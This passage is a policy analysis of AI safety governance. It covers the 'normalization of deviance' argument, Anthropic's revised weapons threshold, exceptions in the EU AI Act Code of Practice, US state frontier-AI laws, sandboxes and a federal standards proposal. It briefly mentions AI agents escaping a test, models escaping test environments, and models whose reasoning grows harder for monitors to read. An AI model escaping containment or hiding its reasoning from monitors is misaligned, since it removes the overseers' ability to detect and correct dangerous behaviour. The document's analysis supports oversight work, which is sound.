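Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are drifting towards failure as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. They draw on Vaughan's account of Challenger, in which repeated deviations without visible harm came to seem acceptable, and on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They identify four mechanisms in these cases that they believe also operate in AI. Some of the argument has direct support, including from Anthropic's own documents, but much of it depends on the comparison with these earlier accidents.

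| Mechanism | Evidence from AI companies | What rests on analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Anthropic gives competition as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause | That people who urge caution must now prove a release unsafe, as engineers had to before Challenger |
| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test results as evidence of safety, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test | That each uneventful release lowers the standard for the next |
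| Structural secrecy, in which information does not reach the people who need it | Safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that products took priority, and Anthropic's missing filter went unnoticed for months | That the way companies are organised caused these problems |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write their own frameworks and judge their own compliance | That oversight has eroded, when there was little to begin with |

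The evidence is thinnest on how companies decide to release models. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted, but they cite mostly general and theoretical work on AI races, some of it from 2014 and 2016, and no records of release decisions. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, and they accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. They write of their AI evidence that "consistency is not proof". They also acknowledge that AI companies are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage.

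They do propose a test. If companies are learning, changes to their frameworks should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become more entrenched. Zhu's results fit part of the second pattern, because most changes to existing promises weakened them and three leading developers have adopted clauses about competitors. But Zhu did not compare the dates of the changes with those of competitors' releases or new safety findings, which is the comparison that could separate the two explanations. Zhu also thanks Barkett for discussing the project at an early stage, so the two works are not entirely independent.

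Anthropic's change to its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons is the closest parallel in the frameworks to NASA's shifting view of O-ring damage. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make these weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, according to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give significant help to people who want to make these weapons but do not reach the new threshold. Based on that description, the models may well have reached the previous threshold.

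Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it is concerned about. That could be true, since "significantly help" is vague and could cover a good search engine. Some of its other conduct is also hard to reconcile with normalization. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did this although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

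The order of events would help settle why Anthropic changed the weapons threshold. If it began the redraft before its tests showed that a model gave significant help, the change looks more like a correction. If it began afterwards, Anthropic may have moved the threshold because a model had reached it. Anthropic could publish both dates without revealing anything dangerous about the tests.

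## Exceptions in AI law and in proposals for AI standards

AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the EU and three US states now have laws that make parts of them binding. The EU's rules allow several exceptions, and companies can use most of them without asking anyone first. Companies have less need for exceptions under the state laws, because they can write a less demanding framework or amend the one they have.

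### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", such as a risk of large-scale cyberattacks. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines.

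The Act gives little detail on how to do all this. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) provides it. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies the chapter covers.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but a company can try to have its model removed from this category by arguing that it is an exception. This is a form of reclassification, though the company has to persuade the regulator, unlike a US agency that relabels its own AI system.

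Companies that stay in the category have five main forms of relief. Several depend on the Model Report, a safety document that a signatory gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model.

| Relief | Test | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative adequate means | The company's own measures satisfy the Act | An explanation, such as a comparison with the Code | The Commission |
| "Similarly safe or safer" model | The model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe | Benchmark scores and a justification in the Model Report | The company, then the AI Office |
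| No outside evaluator | The company searched early and could not appoint a qualified one | A justification in the Model Report | The company, then the AI Office |
| Alternative security measure | It achieves the same objective as the listed measure | A justification in the Model Report | The company, then the AI Office |
| Late Model Report, by up to 15 business days | The AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith | An interim report with the reasons for release | The AI Office |

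The three middle rows describe recorded deviations, not waivers, because the company decides for itself and the AI Office reads its reasons around the time of release.

### Complying outside the Code

Article 55(2) of the Act requires a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission expects the company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

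For example, a company might have its own staff test its models where the Code calls for outside testers. In its gap analysis, the company would note the difference and explain why its internal tests are good enough, perhaps because the testers report directly to the board. The company does not have to follow the Code measure by measure, but anyone judging whether its measures are "adequate" will naturally compare them with the Code's.

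Companies that have not signed the Code may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. This is reasonable in exchange for the extra freedom, since it directs scrutiny to the companies the regulator understands least.

Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to use this route. Whether it has satisfied the Commission is not public. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The requests on safety covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients.

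Companies that sign can still face questions from the Commission. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices.

### Lighter duties for similar models

The Code's most useful relief is for a model that resembles an earlier, safe one. The earlier model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

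The company then compares the two models one risk at a time. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen, and it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. If the new model passes, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk. A model that passes for every risk does not need a new Model Report every six months.

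Waiving repeat tests makes sense for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, because running them all again would take up evaluators' time and reveal little. A company's most capable new model should rarely qualify for the waiver, because it will usually score higher than the last one.

The exception's weak point is that the reference model can change. Suppose a company releases ten models in a row, each scoring one point higher than the last on a biology test marked out of 100, and treats the one-point difference as negligible every time. Each model can become the reference for the next once it has completed the Code's process, so the tenth could score ten points higher than the original reference model without an outside evaluator having tested any of the ten for biological risk. NASA's engineers similarly judged new O-ring damage against damage they had already accepted. The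 Code does require a wide safety margin where the evidence is uncertain, but it would be safer to compare every model with the original as well.

If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime unless its own risks have become unacceptable.

Outsiders may not find out that a company has used this relief. The Code calls for public summaries of Model Reports only where they are needed to assess or reduce risk, and never for a "similarly safe or safer" model. No use of the relief is publicly known, but that would probably be true even if companies used it often.

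### If a company cannot find an evaluator

The Code normally requires independent evaluators, in addition to the company's own staff, to evaluate a model. A company is excused from this requirement if it searches early (for example, through a public call lasting 20 business days), promptly notifies the evaluators it has identified, and still cannot appoint a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

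This exception depends on whether finding a qualified evaluator is impossible, which the company partly controls. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, good security and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks, so a call open for 20 business days followed by 20 of testing takes eight weeks. A company that opens its call five weeks before the planned release leaves too little testing time for anyone who answers near the end of the call. The AI Office should therefore ask when the search began, what the company offered to pay, and why it rejected each applicant.

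It should also ask what the company did about the uncertainty, because a statement in the Model Report that the company "took the uncertainty into account" would not protect anyone. The company could, for example, lower the test score at which it stops a release, or limit access to the model until an outsider has examined it.

The security relief is easier to judge because the Code pairs each listed measure with an objective. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to a model's stored parameters (the numbers that make it work). The listed measure includes strong encryption, with the keys kept on a particular kind of security chip. A company could use different hardware if it shows that the parameters would be just as hard for a thief to read.

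Models less capable than one anybody can download are fully exempt from the security commitment. Guarding a model closely achieves little if a thief could get a better one for free.

### Departures that a signatory records

The Code also covers noncompliance that no waiver or exception permits. At least once a year, a company must assess how well it has followed its framework, record each failure and the reasons for it, and plan how to prevent any that might recur. It must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think something has seriously undermined its compliance.

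The Code does not require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, so the company can keep a list of past failures in its files until the Office asks for information on compliance. But it must send the Office its framework and any update within five business days of approving them, and an update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

The AI Office has also tried to limit the use of clauses that let companies relax their safeguards because of competitors. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German account of the same meeting, adds that the Office expects strict standards of evidence and procedure. CADE's account does not define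 exceptional circumstances. Because AI companies compete constantly, the limit will have little effect unless the Office refuses to treat ordinary competition as exceptional.

An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers argues that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Their criticism applies to every relief in the table, because the AI Office needs to be able to check the facts behind a justification to judge it well.

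### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the framework duty applies | Now | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, including breaches of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The attorney general enforces the law |
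| Changing the framework | The company publishes a material change and a justification within 30 days | Similar to California | The company publishes a material change and a justification within 30 days |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut New York's penalties to well below the act's original $10 million and $30 million, bringing them closer to California's. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law in both New York and Illinois, so a member of the public can't sue a company for breaking its framework.

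The penalties may be too small to change a commercial decision. California's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue. If postponing a release for two weeks would cost such a company $5 million, paying for one violation is cheaper even if the state is certain to find out. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might add to the cost. EU fines for general-purpose AI can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

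A company can also amend its framework to drop a test it does not want to run. It must publish the change and a reason within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. In California, the public might read about the change only after the company has released the model. This arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise little, because an ambitious framework is easier to break. An enforceable duty to publish and justify changes is still an improvement on the silent revisions that Zhu found.

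Illinois alone requires independent audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the first audits take place at the start of 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state.

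Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor has to decide whether the company "substantially" complied. This is a sensible test for a company with hundreds of commitments, some of them trivial, but an auditor could give a favourable overall opinion without mentioning a missed evaluation. Auditors could prevent this by listing every departure they find, even those that do not change their conclusion.

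Employees may notice a departure from a standard before an auditor does. California requires large developers to let staff who handle risk report violations anonymously within the company, and it protects those who report to the attorney general. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also requires an anonymous channel, with quarterly summaries to officers and directors, and lets employees use a state hotline.

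### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while a regulator relaxes certain rules or penalties. The AI Act provides for sandboxes in every EU country. The Act still applies in a sandbox, but a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined under it. The company remains liable for any harm to other people. Uuk reports that member states compared their experiences with sandboxes in November 2026.

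Some American sandboxes go further and waive rules. Utah has made agreements with individual companies since 2024, including one that lets an AI system renew certain prescriptions. Texas allows tests of up to 36 months under an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The state cannot waive that law's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage people to harm themselves. These prohibitions form a short list of absolute rules, and the Department of Homeland Security's AI directive has no such list.

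The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a federal regulatory sandbox for AI. A company could ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal regulation that hinders an AI product, and would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a new version might be hard to pass.

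If officials approve renewals as readily as the hazardous-materials regulator did, a two-year waiver will in practice last ten years. The science office also promotes American AI, so it has the same conflict of interest as an agency's chief AI officer.

These programmes suit products that a few people can test under supervision, such as medical tools. None is aimed mainly at the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks cover. A sandbox offers much less protection if the danger is that a model will escape its test environment or help someone make a weapon.

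### A federal minimum that cannot fall

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has no waiver procedure. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, and the regulator would revise those standards periodically.

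The standards could never fall below a level the regulator had already set. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement only if safety research produces a better method and the public's margin of safety does not shrink. This applies an equivalence test to the rule itself rather than to one applicant, so every company would benefit from the change at the same time.

Government examiners would test the models and inspect each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. They would assess whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI points out that both testing and inspection are necessary. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that the company never ran the tests. Private auditors might later take over some of the work, but the government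 would still conduct some examinations and impose all the penalties.

If people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the company would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolve it. Uncertainty would therefore delay the company, whereas a company using the Code's reliefs can usually release first and answer questions later.

If minimums can only rise, a regulator can't reverse a mistake, so it may set them low at first or delay raising them. MISRA withdrew a long-standing coding rule in 2025, and any body that writes technical rules will sometimes want to do the same. ARI's exception for better methods covers a rule that another method can replace. It is less clear whether the exception covers a rule that never did any good, because someone would have to show that dropping the rule leaves the margin unchanged. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress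 renewed it, which limits how long a mistake could last.

### Reviews, safe harbours and records that expire

Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025 that outside reviewers should check whether AI companies follow their own frameworks. Such a review could list every departure, how serious it was, and whether the company had already recorded it. Knowing which departures the company had recorded would be especially useful, because it would show how far to trust the company's own records. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews cost money and can damage a company's reputation or expose its secrets. Checking whether a company follows its framework also doesn't fix weaknesses in the framework itself.

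A safe harbour would reduce the penalty for a company that finds and reports its own violation. Under a version of this in Texas's AI law, a company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review if it substantially follows a recognised risk framework. The EPA's Audit Policy, with its deadlines and exclusions, would be a better model for frontier developers. Under a similar policy, a developer that skipped a test could report it within three weeks, run the test, and pay a smaller penalty than if an inspector had found out.

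ARI rejects safe harbours based on examination results or compliance. It would protect a company that corrects errors in its filings in good faith, and would never penalise a truthful disclosure by itself, though the company could still face a penalty for the violation it disclosed. ARI's plan therefore relies more on examiners finding violations than on companies reporting them. That could work with a handful of companies and examiners who visit constantly, but a regulator with a small staff would probably need to offer some leniency.

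Another design would make proof of compliance expire. A conformance record would show that a particular version of a model met certain requirements on a certain date. It would lapse after, say, six months, or as soon as the company gave the model new tools. The company could not offer the model without a current record, much as an airline cannot fly a plane with an unrepaired fault after the repair deadline.

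The Code requires a Model Report to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months. But nothing in the Code automatically removes a model from the market when its report is out of date. Automatic removal would be stricter and would make a missing test easy to notice, but it would work badly if reviewers copied the old record and changed the date.

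### One skipped evaluation

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. On 1 March 2028, with all the laws still in force in their present form, it releases a model without this test because the testing team fell behind.

None of the Code's exceptions clearly excuses this. The exemption for when no evaluator is available covers only outside evaluations, so the company would still have to run its own. It could reuse earlier results if they were still appropriate, but not if the new model was much more capable. The company should have postponed the release.

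| System | If the company is open about it | If the company says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU, inside the Code | The AI Office learns from the Model Report on 1 March, or by 22 March if it accepts a late report | The AI Office may notice missing results or hear from an employee; the company's own yearly assessment should record the failure by March 2029 |
| EU, outside the Code | The AI Office learns when the company explains its methods or answers a request | The AI Office may learn from an employee or its own investigation |
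| California | The public can learn from the transparency report at release | The attorney general may learn from an employee |
| New York | The public can learn from the transparency report at release | The state may learn from a leak, with no whistleblower protection in the act |
| Illinois | The public can learn from the transparency report at release | An auditor may find it within about a year, and a summary follows |
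| ARI's proposal | Examiners would probably learn before release | Examiners could find it at a scheduled inspection, possibly before release |
| Compliance review | The reviewer learns when the review takes place | The reviewer may find it if the sample includes this test |
| Safe harbour | The regulator learns within the reporting period | Nobody learns any sooner |
| Expiring record | Anyone who checks the register sees that a required test is missing | Anyone who checks sees the same, unless the company falsifies the record |

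The entries for the three states apply only if someone compares the company's transparency report with its framework line by line. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and the steps it took to follow the framework, but a company could describe the tests it ran without mentioning the one it skipped. Claiming to have followed the framework in full after skipping a test could be a separate violation in California, where a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

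The skipped test is also not in itself a "critical safety incident" under California's law, a term that covers events such as a death caused by loss of control of a model. The state's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would therefore apply only if such an incident occurred. Under a policy like Anthropic's, the company would report the skipped test in a later Risk Report if it considered the departure noteworthy.

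Only ARI's proposal and the expiring record give anyone outside the company a good chance of stopping the release. Under the others, people may be using the model before any outsider learns about the test.

### Should AI standards allow waivers at all?

The argument for a standard without waivers is stronger for frontier AI than for most of the activities in earlier sections. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. These companies are rich enough to run a test or wait for an evaluator. Postponing a new model also usually leaves its users with the old one, whereas an aid agency that stops delivering nine litres of water leaves people with none.

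The possible harm is also severe, and some of it would be irreversible. A company that wants a waiver will usually know far more about its model than the official who decides. The pressure to grant one will be greatest just before a release, when the company has already spent most of the money.

The main argument for exceptions is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Suppose a standard requires monitors to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A later model might do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. The Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A rule with no exceptions would ban such a model even if the company had found a better way to detect dangerous behaviour. If the rule required only that monitors read whatever text the model produced, the company could comply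 and detect almost nothing.

Strict rules can also delay safety improvements. A company that discovers a way around its model's biological safeguards may need to release a corrected version within days. If every version needs eight weeks of outside recruitment and testing, people could exploit the flaw in the meantime. The Code's relief for "similarly safe or safer" models helps here because the corrected version would be no more capable than the old one.

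These examples justify flexibility about methods more than about the level of safety. A standard could fix how much risk is acceptable and let a company replace a required test with another that it shows is at least as good. A company that could not show this would have to wait. The Code's drafters wanted regular reviews of the Code and, in very rare cases, emergency updates with immediate effect, which would keep the rules current for every company at once.

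It is hard to prove that one test is as good as another. A company could run both on the same set of models, including some deliberately trained to be dangerous, and compare how many of the dangerous models each test caught. If the old test caught 18 of 20 and the new one caught 19, the difference could easily be due to chance, and neither result would show how well the tests work on a model with abilities that none of the 20 had.
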